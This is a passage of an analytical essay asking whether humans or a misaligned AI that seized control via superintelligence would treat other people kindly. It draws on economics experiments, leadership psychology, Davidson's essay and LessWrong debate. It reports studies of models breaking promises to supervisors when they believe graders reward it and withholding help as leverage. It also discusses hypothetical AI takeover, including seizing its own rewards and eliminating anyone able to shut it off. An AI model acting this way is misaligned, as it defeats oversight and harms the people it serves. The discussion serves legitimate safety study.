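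This suggests that Norway did well mainly because democracy came before the oil, although its lower dependence on oil may also have helped. Outsiders could benefit from earlier democratic institutions only if those institutions survived. Norwegians share in the oil money because they can vote out a government that steals it, and people under an all-powerful group could not do that. A group that took over a healthy democracy might keep some of its habits, such as feeling that everyone is entitled to a doctor. But Norway's example shows what voters do for themselves, so it is weak evidence of what they would receive from rulers who no longer needed their consent.

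### Giving from total security

Nobody in these examples was as rich or as safe as the controllers would be. The richest person alive has wealth worth less than 1% of the world's annual output, and has to obey the law and worry about rivals. Obiang took power in a coup and has had to guard against another ever since, and Qatar relies on foreign allies for its defence. Some of Obiang's and Qatar's meanness may therefore come from fear, as Herd would expect. Some of the generosity of billionaires and democracies may come from a need for approval, and that need might also fade once nobody could threaten them.

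Laboratory experiments remove most of the danger, but they can't make participants as rich as a group that controlled superintelligence would be. A student who keeps $10 can spend it on lunch, while a controller who had already spent all they could on themselves would have no such use for the last millionth of their fortune. Researchers also can't recruit the people who would win a struggle for superintelligence, who might be much kinder or much crueller than the people anyone has studied.

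## Whether status and the wish to dominate would cancel the gift

A controller who cares about standing above other people loses rank whenever outsiders live better. Economic growth reduces the material sacrifice that kindness requires, but it does not necessarily reduce this loss of rank.

Suppose that a gift raises the outsiders' welfare by an amount D. The controller gains a × D from altruism and loses b × D because the gap has narrowed. Let k be the satisfaction the controller gives up by paying for the gift. The controller gives only if:

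a − b > k / D

For a controller with diminishing returns, k shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, so the decision comes to depend only on whether a is larger than b. If a is 0.002 and b is 0.001, the controller gives once k falls below a thousandth of D. If the values are swapped, the controller never gives, however rich they become. They would even gain by making the outsiders worse off, and a superintelligence would let them do that with little sacrifice too.

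The balance could also change as outsiders' lives improve. Many people are more troubled by a starving stranger than by one who lacks a large house. A controller's a might therefore exceed b while the outsiders were hungry, but fall below it once they were comfortable. The outsiders would then get enough to live on, but nothing as large as a moon.

### How much the gap would narrow

Defenders of the argument can reply that the gift would hardly narrow the gap. A galaxy has more than a billion billion times the mass of the Moon, so someone who owned a moon could not overtake someone who owned a galaxy. Whether this reassures the controller depends on how they measure rank.

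Suppose the economy grows a millionfold and a controller owns a tenth of it, which gives the controller an income 800 trillion times today's average. The controller pays to raise the incomes of all 8 billion outsiders from a tenth of today's average to a hundred times today's average.

| What the controller cares about | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Order: who is above whom | Above every outsider | Above every outsider |
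| Difference in income, in units of today's average | About 800 trillion | About 799 trillion |
| Ratio of the controller's income to an outsider's | About 8,000 trillion | About 8 trillion |
| Control over others | Outsiders must obey to eat | Outsiders have less need to obey |

A controller who cares about rank loses nothing by giving, and one who cares about the gap between its wealth and other people's loses about 0.1%, nearly all of it the cost of the gift itself. The optimistic reply works for both, but it fails for a controller who cares about the ratio, which falls about a thousandfold. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the ratio, that fall reduces satisfaction by the same amount however rich the controller is. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone feeling the difference between a ratio of 8,000 trillion and one of 8 trillion. The status objection is more convincing if the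 controller wants control over people, because people who already have food and a home are harder to order about.

Rank could still matter among the controllers. If two of them had fortunes within 0.1% of each other, the richer one would fall behind by paying for the whole gift. They could avoid this if each paid the same share.

### Whom people want to be ahead of

In a survey published in 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays, so a controller might resent outsiders' leisure less than their wealth.

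The choice was hypothetical, and anyone who took the larger income would also have been poorer than everyone around them. The answers therefore can't show whether people enjoy being ahead or only dislike being behind. This matters because controllers would be far ahead of the outsiders whatever they gave. The economist John Ifcher and his colleagues tested the two feelings separately in an experiment that measured people's well-being. They found that people disliked being poorer than others, but found no evidence that they liked being richer. Epper and colleagues, who combined experiments with survey data, found that a dislike of being better off than others helps explain who gives to charity. For people who feel that way, a narrower gap is a benefit, so b is negative.

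Fear of falling to the bottom seems to be stronger than the wish to stay far above it. In *Last-place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014) gave players different sums of money, $1 apart, and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then had to give an extra $2 to the person directly above or directly below. Players almost always gave it to the person below, even though this dropped them a place. But the second-to-last player, who would have dropped to last, gave it to the person above between a quarter and half of the time.

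Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, repeated the study and found no special fear of last place, which makes the original result less secure. When they changed the design so that players kept the same rank from round to round, they found both that fear and a general dislike of letting people change places. Xie, Ho and colleagues, in *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, found that adults were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed the existing ranking. Nomadic Tibetan herders disliked such reversals especially strongly, and children began to object to them at six or seven.

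None of these findings gives controllers much reason to withhold the gift, since the gift would not move any outsider past them. People with slightly more than the outsiders might object more. In a survey of low-paid American workers, Kuziemko and colleagues found that support for raising the minimum wage was weakest among those earning up to a dollar above the current minimum. A controller's guards and household staff might similarly resent seeing everyone else raised to their level. A controller with an obedient superintelligence would need few such people, but some of them might influence the controller's decisions.

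People also tend to compare themselves with those around them. Herd observes that the powerful concentrate on competing with rivals and rarely torment individuals. If controllers compare themselves mainly with one another, how well outsiders live would have little effect on how successful the controllers feel.

### Paying to make other people poorer

Many people will give up money to make someone else poorer. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment at the University of Warwick with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Everyone first won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Those two ended up with about £11 on average, compared with £6 for the others. Players could then anonymously destroy one another's money, but not take it.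 Destroying £1 cost them between 2p and 25p.

In the main sessions, 62.5% of players destroyed some of the other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected players to stop at a price of 25p. Players destroyed less at that price, but just as many took part, and on average they spent about 15% of their own earnings on it. If spite depends this little on price, controllers would not need to be rich to act on it.

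Most of the destruction targeted the rich, however. Players without the alphabetical bonus went after the money that others had received unfairly, and controllers would have no richer outsiders to resent. Some favoured players did attack poorer ones. About 15% of the favoured players who destroyed money in the main sessions took at least as much from the disadvantaged players as from the other favoured one. Many may have acted because they expected to be attacked. One wrote that he knew the others would "fry" him, so he fried them first. Controllers would not have this motive, because outsiders could not attack them.

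Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, also removed envy and profit as motives. They paid 40 Dutch students to evaluate magazine advertisements and paired them anonymously. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay, at no cost and for no reward. In one version, the victim could see exactly what the partner had done. In the other, a random loss of up to €1.60 hid most of the partner's damage.

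Students destroyed their partners' money in 8.5% of decisions when the partners could see who had done it. When students could hide it, they did so in 39.4% of decisions and destroyed about a fifth of the most they could. Students who had less work, and so earned less, were no more destructive than the others. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had restrained people in the open version. In both versions, destruction jumped in the final round, after which no one could take revenge.

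This result is more worrying for outsiders than that of the Warwick experiment, because controllers would never have to fear retaliation. But the sample of 40 people was very small, the sums were tiny, and students who had spent hours rating advertisements may have been bored. Some may also have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same.

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample of 24,086 participants from 95 studies, who could reduce other people's earnings without any financial gain. They did so in about 30% of cases. The rate ranged from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games that invite a feud, so a controller's behaviour might depend heavily on whether they saw outsiders as partners or enemies.

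Players who were ahead by luck destroyed money less often than other players did. That is encouraging, since controllers would be ahead of everyone, but the difference disappeared when Karakostas and colleagues looked only at games like those of Zizzo and Abbink and allowed for other influences. In the same games, players destroyed more of the money of people outside their own group, which is worrying for people whose nationality or religion differs from the controllers'. People also destroyed money somewhat less often when it cost them something, so they might be slightly more cruel in an economy where cruelty cost them nothing.

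These games do not show whether a is larger than b. Someone who destroys a stranger's 80 cents for fun might still want that stranger to have food and medicine. Most of the players could not give money away, so they could not show generosity as well as spite. Most people gave money in the dictator games, which allowed them to.

### Whether power makes people care less

A controller who began with more goodwill than spite might not stay that way. Psychologists have often reported that power makes people less considerate, but much of the best-known evidence is weak. Philip Zimbardo stopped his mock prison at Stanford University after six days in 1971 because student guards were mistreating student prisoners. Thibault Le Texier later found from the recordings that the organisers had coached the guards, so the experiment shows little about what power does by itself.

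In 2006 Adam Galinsky and his colleagues reported that feeling powerful made people worse at taking another person's point of view. They asked participants to draw the letter E on their foreheads. About a third of those who had just written about a time they had power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with about an eighth of those who had written about being powerless. Researchers at 20 universities later repeated an experiment from the same paper with more than 2,000 students and found no clear effect.

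Claims that rich people are more selfish have also been challenged. Paul Piff and his colleagues reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to cut off pedestrians. But when James Andreoni and two colleagues deliberately sent letters to the wrong addresses in a Dutch city, rich households returned more of them than poor ones. Once the researchers accounted for the pressures of poverty, the two groups seemed about equally considerate.

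Experiments that give people real power over others' pay are more relevant. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn, and leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers and more options. A second study, of 240 people, found that honest leaders behaved better at first, but that over time power made them behave worse too. This counts against Herd's hope that secure power would improve people. But the leaders were taking money they could use, whereas a controller with a superintelligence would not need to take anything from outsiders.

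### How common cruel traits are among leaders

The people who win control may also care less about others to begin with. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes shallow emotions, manipulation and a lack of empathy. In 2010 Paul Babiak and two colleagues assessed 203 managers whom American companies had picked for training programmes. About 4% reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy, compared with roughly 1% of the general population. The chance that a group of ten includes at least one such person is about 10% at the 1% rate and about a third at the 4% rate.

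Those managers were not a random sample, and broader evidence suggests a smaller difference. When Karen Landay and her colleagues combined many studies in 2019, they found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader, which would explain about half a per cent of the variation in who becomes one. Autocrats may be worse than managers. In a study by Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, experts rated 14 autocrats as less agreeable, more narcissistic and more psychopathic than 143 other politicians. But the experts knew how these leaders had governed, so they may have inferred a cruel personality from cruel policies.

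A lack of empathy is less dangerous to outsiders than a taste for cruelty. In the model, a psychopathic controller may have an a close to zero. If b is also close to zero, the controller is indifferent, and another controller can provide the gift. A sadist enjoys other people's suffering, so a is negative, and a sadistic controller would want the outsiders to live badly even without caring about rank.

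Mild sadism may be fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes an experiment in which 71 people chose between several unpleasant tasks. About 27% chose to drop live insects into a grinder, and 34% chose to clean toilets. A hidden barrier kept the insects safe. Those who chose the grinder scored highest as a group on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses, and the more sadistic among them said they had enjoyed the task more. Killing insects is very different from torturing people, and some participants may just have found it the least unpleasant option.

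Nobody has reliable figures for sadism among national leaders or the heads of AI companies. Herd, one of the two debaters in the LessWrong debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, guessed in the comments that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others. He based this on his own reading about personality, and added that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. Even a low rate would matter a great deal if one person ruled everybody.

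### Being ahead, being admired and being obeyed

People who want status may want to be ahead of others, to be admired, or to have others submit. A controller who only wants to be ahead can give every outsider a moon and keep the galaxies. Of these wishes, only the wish for submission requires some outsiders to live badly.

In *Open Thread 415*, Scott Alexander points out that wealth is just one kind of status. Jeff Bezos, Dolly Parton and the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai have different kinds of high status. Controllers could therefore each be first at something, and outsiders could be famous singers or athletes without threatening a controller's position. That would not satisfy someone who had to be first at everything. The Roman emperor Nero entered the chariot race at Olympia in 67 AD, fell out of his chariot, and still received the prize. Under a ruler like Nero, an outsider who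 sang better than the ruler might be safer hiding that talent.

Herd argued that good treatment is the easiest way to win admiration, which would give a controller who wants admiration a reason to be kind. He also expected forced praise to lose much of its appeal, since the controller would know that people had no choice. If he is right, a vain controller might be more generous than a modest one, and might want outsiders to be educated and free enough for their praise to mean something.

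Much depends on whose admiration the controller wants. Herd concedes that being horrible wins status with some crowds. A controller who wanted to impress ruthless allies might treat outsiders harshly to look strong, and one who wanted to impress a religious movement might persecute unbelievers. Outsiders would benefit from the controller's vanity only if the controller cared about their opinion or that of people who sympathised with them.

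Submission is harder to reconcile with a good life, though it can come with luxury. Louis XIV's courtiers lived in great comfort at Versailles and competed for the honour of helping him dress, but they had their own estates and titles, and most of them wanted to be there. An outsider who could not leave or refuse an order would not have a good life, even with the same comforts.

Herd treats the wish to dominate as partly separate from goodwill, so a person could sincerely wish others well and still want them to obey. Such a controller could give outsiders homes, food and medicine on condition that they obeyed, and take everything away from anyone who refused. The arrangement would look generous to someone who measured only the outsiders' standard of living.

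## Whether human controllers or a misaligned AI would be kinder

A misaligned AI would probably not want servants or courtiers, so outsiders under its rule might escape the humiliations that a domineering person would impose. But it might also see no reason to keep anybody alive. The hopeful arguments about human controllers and about AI both start from the premise that kindness would take few resources. They rest on different assumptions about whoever is in charge, however, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

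### The two arguments side by side

| | Human controllers | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller has to pay for | Lavish lives for everyone | Usually just survival |
| Where concern would come from | Evolved sympathy and upbringing | Training on human writing and feedback |
| Returns to resources | Diminishing for comforts, linear for some projects | Unknown, and quite possibly linear |
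| Malice | Certainly exists, and may be more common among people who seize power | Less likely, but possible |
| Need for allies | Strong during a takeover, weak afterwards | Possibly weak throughout |
| Evidence | Thousands of years of rulers, none of them this secure | A few years of much weaker systems |

Human controllers and a misaligned AI should be held to the same standard when asking which would be kinder. Optimists about AI would count it as a success if an AI kept everyone alive in an underground shelter, but optimists about humans expect more than that from a human ruler. If the standard is survival, human controllers look much safer, since few of them would want everyone else dead. It is more doubtful that either would give everyone a lavish life.

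Human concern for others is easier to believe in than an AI's because we can observe where it comes from. Almost every human controller would have had parents and friends and grown up among people who expected some decency. An AI's concern would have to come from its training, and Christiano and Soares disagreed about whether training would leave it with any real kindness.

A person also has one body and limited hours in the day, so at least some of their wants are limited. An AI could copy itself as often as its hardware allowed, and every copy might want more hardware. Human controllers who uploaded their minds could also copy themselves, but only if they wanted to.

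A person who seizes power needs helpers for at least part of the takeover, and most helpers have relatives among the outsiders. An engineer who joins a coup has a reason to ask the leader to look after their parents. An AI might use copies of itself instead of human helpers. If it needed people early on, perhaps to build its hardware, it could promise them safety, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it had won, just as nobody could make a human leader keep one.

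### Davidson's case against human rulers

In January 2025, Tom Davidson questioned whether a human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI, as many people who fear such an AI assume. His essay became Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

He first argues that ordinary people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas ordinary current AI models are patient, honest and selfless. He attributes the difference to what each has gained from behaving badly. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from small selfish acts that nobody notices. Developers, by contrast, try to reward models only for good behaviour. They can also monitor much of a model's reasoning, which no parent can do with a child.

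Davidson expects the people who would actually seize power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Personality research supports only a weak link between psychopathy and leadership in general, but people who seize the whole world would be a much more unusual group. Some might also be sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange aims would have no grudges, though it could still cause great suffering as a side effect of pursuing those aims.

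Another of his reasons is that an AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it should be less likely than a person to make a disastrous mistake, such as mishandling a threat from a rival. But a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI's advice.

Davidson admits that future models may be less pleasant than today's. Developers are running out of internet text, so they will train models more on tasks that a program can score, such as writing software. This training rewards a model for making constant progress and avoiding anything the task does not require. A model with those habits might care somewhat about people and still use most of the universe for something worthless. Davidson suggests training coding models in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, and sometimes scoring the models on how well they treat both groups.

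He also agrees with Herd that people with dark traits often behave badly because it gets them something, and that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to. Even so, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

### Why an AI that seized power might be worse than most AIs

The main difficulty for Davidson, as he recognises, is that an AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed. Developers are trying to build AI that does not seize power, so if an AI did so anyway, their attempt to give it good values might have failed as well. We also know less about what an AI would want than about what humans want. Most people like friendship, games and pleasure, but an AI might care about something no human would recognise as valuable.

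Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose people's kindness scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AIs' scores average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because we are much less sure what AIs will be like. Suppose also that any person or AI scoring below −2 would seize power if they could. That group includes about 2% of people, who average about −2.4, and 16% of AIs, which average about −3.6. So the AIs that would seize power are less kind on average than the people who would, even though AIs overall are kinder than people.

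Davidson doubts that a takeover would select so directly for bad values. He thinks whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want the world to be like. A well-meaning AI might take over because it expected to do more good in charge. Its developers would have failed to make it accept human control, but they might still have made it care about people.

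In the example, if readiness to seize power were unrelated to kindness, the people who took over would average 0 in kindness and the AIs would average 1, so the AIs would be the kinder rulers. If the same proportions of people and AIs took power, the two groups would be equally kind when the correlation between unkindness and readiness to seize power was about 0.45 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). Nobody knows the real correlation for people, let alone for AIs that do not exist yet.

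### What Davidson's readers replied

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, commented on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thought Davidson would be right if alignment turned out to be easy and wrong if it turned out to be hard. He expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment much harder. Davidson asked whether this affected how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it was. Hubinger answered that it affected both, because training that made alignment harder would also leave an AI with worse values.

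Davidson had argued that an AI would probably care about things people could understand, because humans and AIs divide the world into similar concepts. Another commenter objected that networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, one network that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong there, but the commenter expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe. The commenter admitted having no strong evidence for this.

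The same commenter thought an AI was much more likely than a person to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that. Someone replied that this had never been tested, because nobody has ever held that much power. They argued that Hitler protected his inner circle but needed its cooperation, and that he might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred.

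The commenter answered that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people. Whether they want love or want everyone to cower before them, they can't get it alone. So the wish to dominate, which makes human rulers so frightening, would also give them a reason to keep people alive. The other side predicted that a ruler would find AI companions just as satisfying, because developers could make them funnier, braver and more attractive than any human. If so, the ruler would not need outsiders, even as an audience.

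They also disagreed about how much survival is worth under a terrible ruler. The first commenter thought it was worth a great deal, because things might improve for the survivors, whereas extinction is permanent. Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader pointed out that a human ruler could ask a superintelligence how to make their power permanent.

The answer also depends on which takeovers one compares. One commenter said that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average future under human control with the average future under AI control. Another suggested comparing futures in which alignment only just succeeded with futures in which it only just failed, since extra work could change those. An AI whose alignment had only just failed would be more likely to have kept some human values, which makes Davidson's view more plausible for these narrow failures than for AI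 takeovers in general.

### How generous current models are

Davidson's claim that current models are nicer than people is the easiest part of his argument to test. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight mostly small models play the dictator game, with ten wordings of the instructions. The models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models didn't split it equally, they usually gave away more than half. But trivial changes could alter the results. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the instructions called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin".

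Models that reason at length before answering tend to be less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models, each with one model that reasoned at length and one that did not. They ran each game 100 times per model.

| Models (without and with extended reasoning) | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma |
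|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 50% and 42% | 95% and 16% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47% and 30% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 49% and 28% | 3% and 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41% and 32% | 100% and 96% |

Even the reasoning models gave strangers at least as much as people typically do. For OpenAI's and Google's models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell much further than giving did, but that game is a poor test of kindness because a player who defects may only have worked out that defecting pays. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern when models could contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models often kept their money and benefited from what others put in, while older kinds of model almost never did.

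A model's behaviour when it no longer needs a partner is more relevant to a takeover. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The partner could not punish a defection in the last round, and the models' behaviour in that round ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection. An AI that had just won control would be in a similar position towards any humans who had helped it.

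The experiment closest to the argument that kindness would require almost no sacrifice let AI agents help each other without giving anything up. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of the same model pieces of information that the others needed to complete paid tasks. An agent could send a copy of any piece and keep the original. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of the best possible result, but OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17%.

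To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sent every request automatically and agents had to decide whether to answer, o3 still reached only 15%, while Gemini reached 99%. When the system answered requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it was capable of the tasks. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". When agents earned a bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks.

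Helping required little of o3, but that was clearly not enough to make it help. It seems to have withheld help to get something in return, not to hurt the others. Outsiders would have nothing to trade, so a superintelligence that shared only in exchange for something would give them nothing. But a superintelligence would also have no bargaining advantage to protect by refusing, so o3's behavior does not show what one with even a faint wish to help would do.

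A model's generosity is also easy to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. By default, it gave away 46% in the dictator game. It gave 49% when the instructions described it as a "generous" player, and 22% when that one word was changed to "selfish". The researchers then identified patterns of activity inside the model that differed between the two cases. Pushing its activity in the generous direction raised the share it entrusted to a partner in another game from 16% to 43%, and pushing the other way cut it to 3%. Human sympathy is much harder to adjust. The controllers of an obedient AI could make it as generous or as selfish as they liked, and an AI that could modify itself might do the same.

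A model's behavior in these games may not predict what it will do even in slightly different games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 tests of how much they valued money, equality, other people and the environment. The results did not consistently predict how the same models behaved when those aims conflicted in games about shared resources.

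A larger problem, as one of Davidson's readers pointed out, is that the models had nothing at stake. The dollars were imaginary, whereas a superintelligence that spared the Earth might be giving up resources it wanted. The models' training data probably also included descriptions of these games, so a model that splits the money equally may be imitating what people consider fair. The studies therefore support Davidson's claim that many current models behave generously, but they provide almost no evidence about what a superintelligence would do with a galaxy.

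### Whether models are kind or are pleasing their graders

Developers train models partly with graders, which are automated processes that score a model's answers. As long as graders reward kindness, a model that cares about people will behave the same as one that only seeks a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It reports on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to increase its capabilities and included no safety training.

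They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. For another, the documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

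The late version was much more sensitive than the early version to what it believed the grader wanted. It broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference when models had to choose whether to falsify a report. They also note that Anthropic found signs of increasing unspoken reasoning about graders while training Claude Fable 5.

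Davidson's optimism depends on the amount of training that rewards good behaviour. But a model that has learned to seek rewards instead of to be good might not be kind after a takeover, however much of this training it had, because no grader would then have power over it. It might seize control of its own rewards and care only about protecting them. Doing so could take few resources, but the model would have a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off.

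These results come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. The late version still kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues showed that training can produce a model whose honesty depends on its beliefs about the grader, but they could not show how common this is or whether a superintelligence would still adjust its behaviour to graders once it could ignore them.

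### Accepting one argument and rejecting the other

Anyone who expects human controllers to help outsiders only because it would take a tiny share of their wealth should expect the same of a misaligned AI. To accept this argument for humans but reject it for AIs, a person needs to identify a relevant difference between the two.

One could argue that nearly all people care a little about others, while an AI might not care at all. This position is consistent and fits well with Herd's view of human rulers. Anyone who holds it must also believe that human sympathy would survive both the struggle for power and the loss of any need for other people. It also makes alignment look like the most important problem, since an obedient AI would leave the decision to people who care at least slightly.

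Davidson's position is closer to the reverse. Someone who accepts the argument for AI but rejects it for humans has to believe that training could make an AI care about people even if it failed to make the AI accept human control. They also have to believe that the people who seized power would be unusually cruel, or would value their status above other people's welfare. On this view, perfect obedience could be dangerous because an obedient AI would carry out whatever a cruel ruler wanted, while a kind AI that could refuse orders might protect outsiders.

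Someone who accepts both arguments must believe that very different minds often have slight concern for others and usually devote some resources to it. They must also explain why linear aims, which value each additional unit of resources equally, would not outweigh that concern in either case. Someone who rejects both arguments could still strongly prefer human control, because they might expect humans to keep outsiders alive in poverty and an AI to kill them.

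### The better typical outcome and the worse extreme

Another view is that human rule would usually turn out better than AI rule but could turn out far worse. Most human controllers would probably let people live, and many would help them. But a few might torture people out of hatred or for pleasure. One of Davidson's readers thought extinction could be better than rule by someone willing to inflict severe suffering.

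How much weight the worst cases deserve depends on how bad they are compared with death. Let a good life count as 1, death as 0 and life under a horrible ruler as −K. Suppose human rule has a 5% chance of being horrible, which is within Herd's range of 1–10%, and otherwise gives everyone a good life. Suppose an AI takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects, and the survivors live equally well. Human rule is then better on average if:

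0.95 − 0.05K > 0.5

This is true as long as K is less than 9, assuming a 5% chance of a horrible ruler. The limit would be 49 if that chance were 1% and 4 if it were 10%, the two ends of Herd's range. Few optimists about AI expect the survivors to live lavishly, though. If their lives were only half as good, the limit in the 5% case would rise to 14.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that an AI would also cause terrible suffering, and it treats human rule as either good or horrible. Another LessWrong reader thought an AI would probably kill everyone, but that the future would probably be pleasant if it didn't. The reader thought human rulers were much less likely to kill everyone, but feared that they would often be comfortable living in paradise while the people around them suffered.

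## Whether the gift would last, and what it would leave out

Even if the controllers turn out to be kind and give every outsider a lavish life, they would have to keep giving for as long as outsiders live. The optimistic argument mostly concerns whether they would start giving.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Let p be the chance, in any one year, that the controllers stop giving and never resume. The chance that the gift lasts t years is then:

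(1 − p)^t

If the gift has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about a 37% chance of lasting a millennium.

| Yearly chance of lasting withdrawal | Gift lasts 100 years | Gift lasts 1,000 years | Gift lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the gift has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, someone who lives for another 80 years has about a 92% chance of receiving it for life. Someone the superintelligence has cured of ageing would receive it for about 1,000 years on average. If losing the gift meant starving, they could expect to live no longer than that, however good the medicine was.

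Any constant yearly risk would eventually end the gift, but the risk might fall as the arrangement became more settled. If it began at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the gift would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever.

Nobody can estimate p, but some things would clearly change it, such as succession. If a new ruler took over every 20 years and each had a 2% chance of ending the gift, that alone would add about 0.1% a year. A ruler who never aged would remove this risk, but people could no longer hope to outlive a cruel one.

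If the controllers had to approve the spending every year, boredom could end the gift, because they might one day not bother. If they had given the superintelligence a standing order to look after everyone, it would continue until somebody told it to stop, and bored rulers might never think to do that.

Beliefs can change a great deal over centuries. Herd expects reflection to make rulers kinder, but a ruler might also adopt a religion that condemns idleness, or decide that digital minds deserve the resources more. A stingy ruler who becomes generous can help only the people still alive, so a few bad decades could do permanent harm.

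The gift would be more likely to last if it had several donors. If three controllers could each support everyone, and each had an independent 0.1% chance a year of losing interest for good, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one was still giving after 1,000 years. But controllers who talk to one another and share an ideology might all lose interest together.

The controllers could also bind themselves by ordering the superintelligence to support the outsiders even if they later told it to stop. No earlier ruler has had a reliable way to do this. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay about rule by AI, similarly argues that if AIs can keep their own values from drifting, even minimal care for humanity could last indefinitely. But a superintelligence with such an order would no longer be fully obedient, and controllers might be reluctant to give up the power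 to overrule it. Scott Alexander observes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that people can never be quite sure what an AI will do, so they may want an off switch.

### Promises that depend on conscience

People who expect to become powerful can promise in advance to be generous. The best-known pledge to give away 10% is run by the charity Giving What We Can. According to its *Pledge to give*, signers promise to give at least 10% of what they earn, for life or until they retire, to the organisations that can best use it to improve other people's lives. The pledge is "enforced solely by your own conscience", and anyone can leave by filling in a form.

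The pledge's wording suits people with salaries. A controller whose machines did all the work might reasonably claim to have retired, and one whose fortune was in shares they never sold might earn very little while becoming the richest person in history. A sincere signer would probably ignore these loopholes, but would also have little need for the pledge.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised much more. In January 2026 they pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported, just as Dario Amodei was warning that concentrated wealth could "break society". *Forbes* then put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth around $21 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the pledge's value at $112 billion when the company went public in November. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could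 be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) noted that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

The amount the founders would have to give away therefore grew about fivefold in ten months. The 20% they would keep grew just as fast, so the promise may be no harder to fulfill than before. One LessWrong commenter did not trust Amodei to keep unenforceable promises, citing what they saw as a broken assurance that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. Anthropic's shares have been trading only since November, so the founders have had too little time to show whether such doubts are fair.

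### Promises that depend on courts

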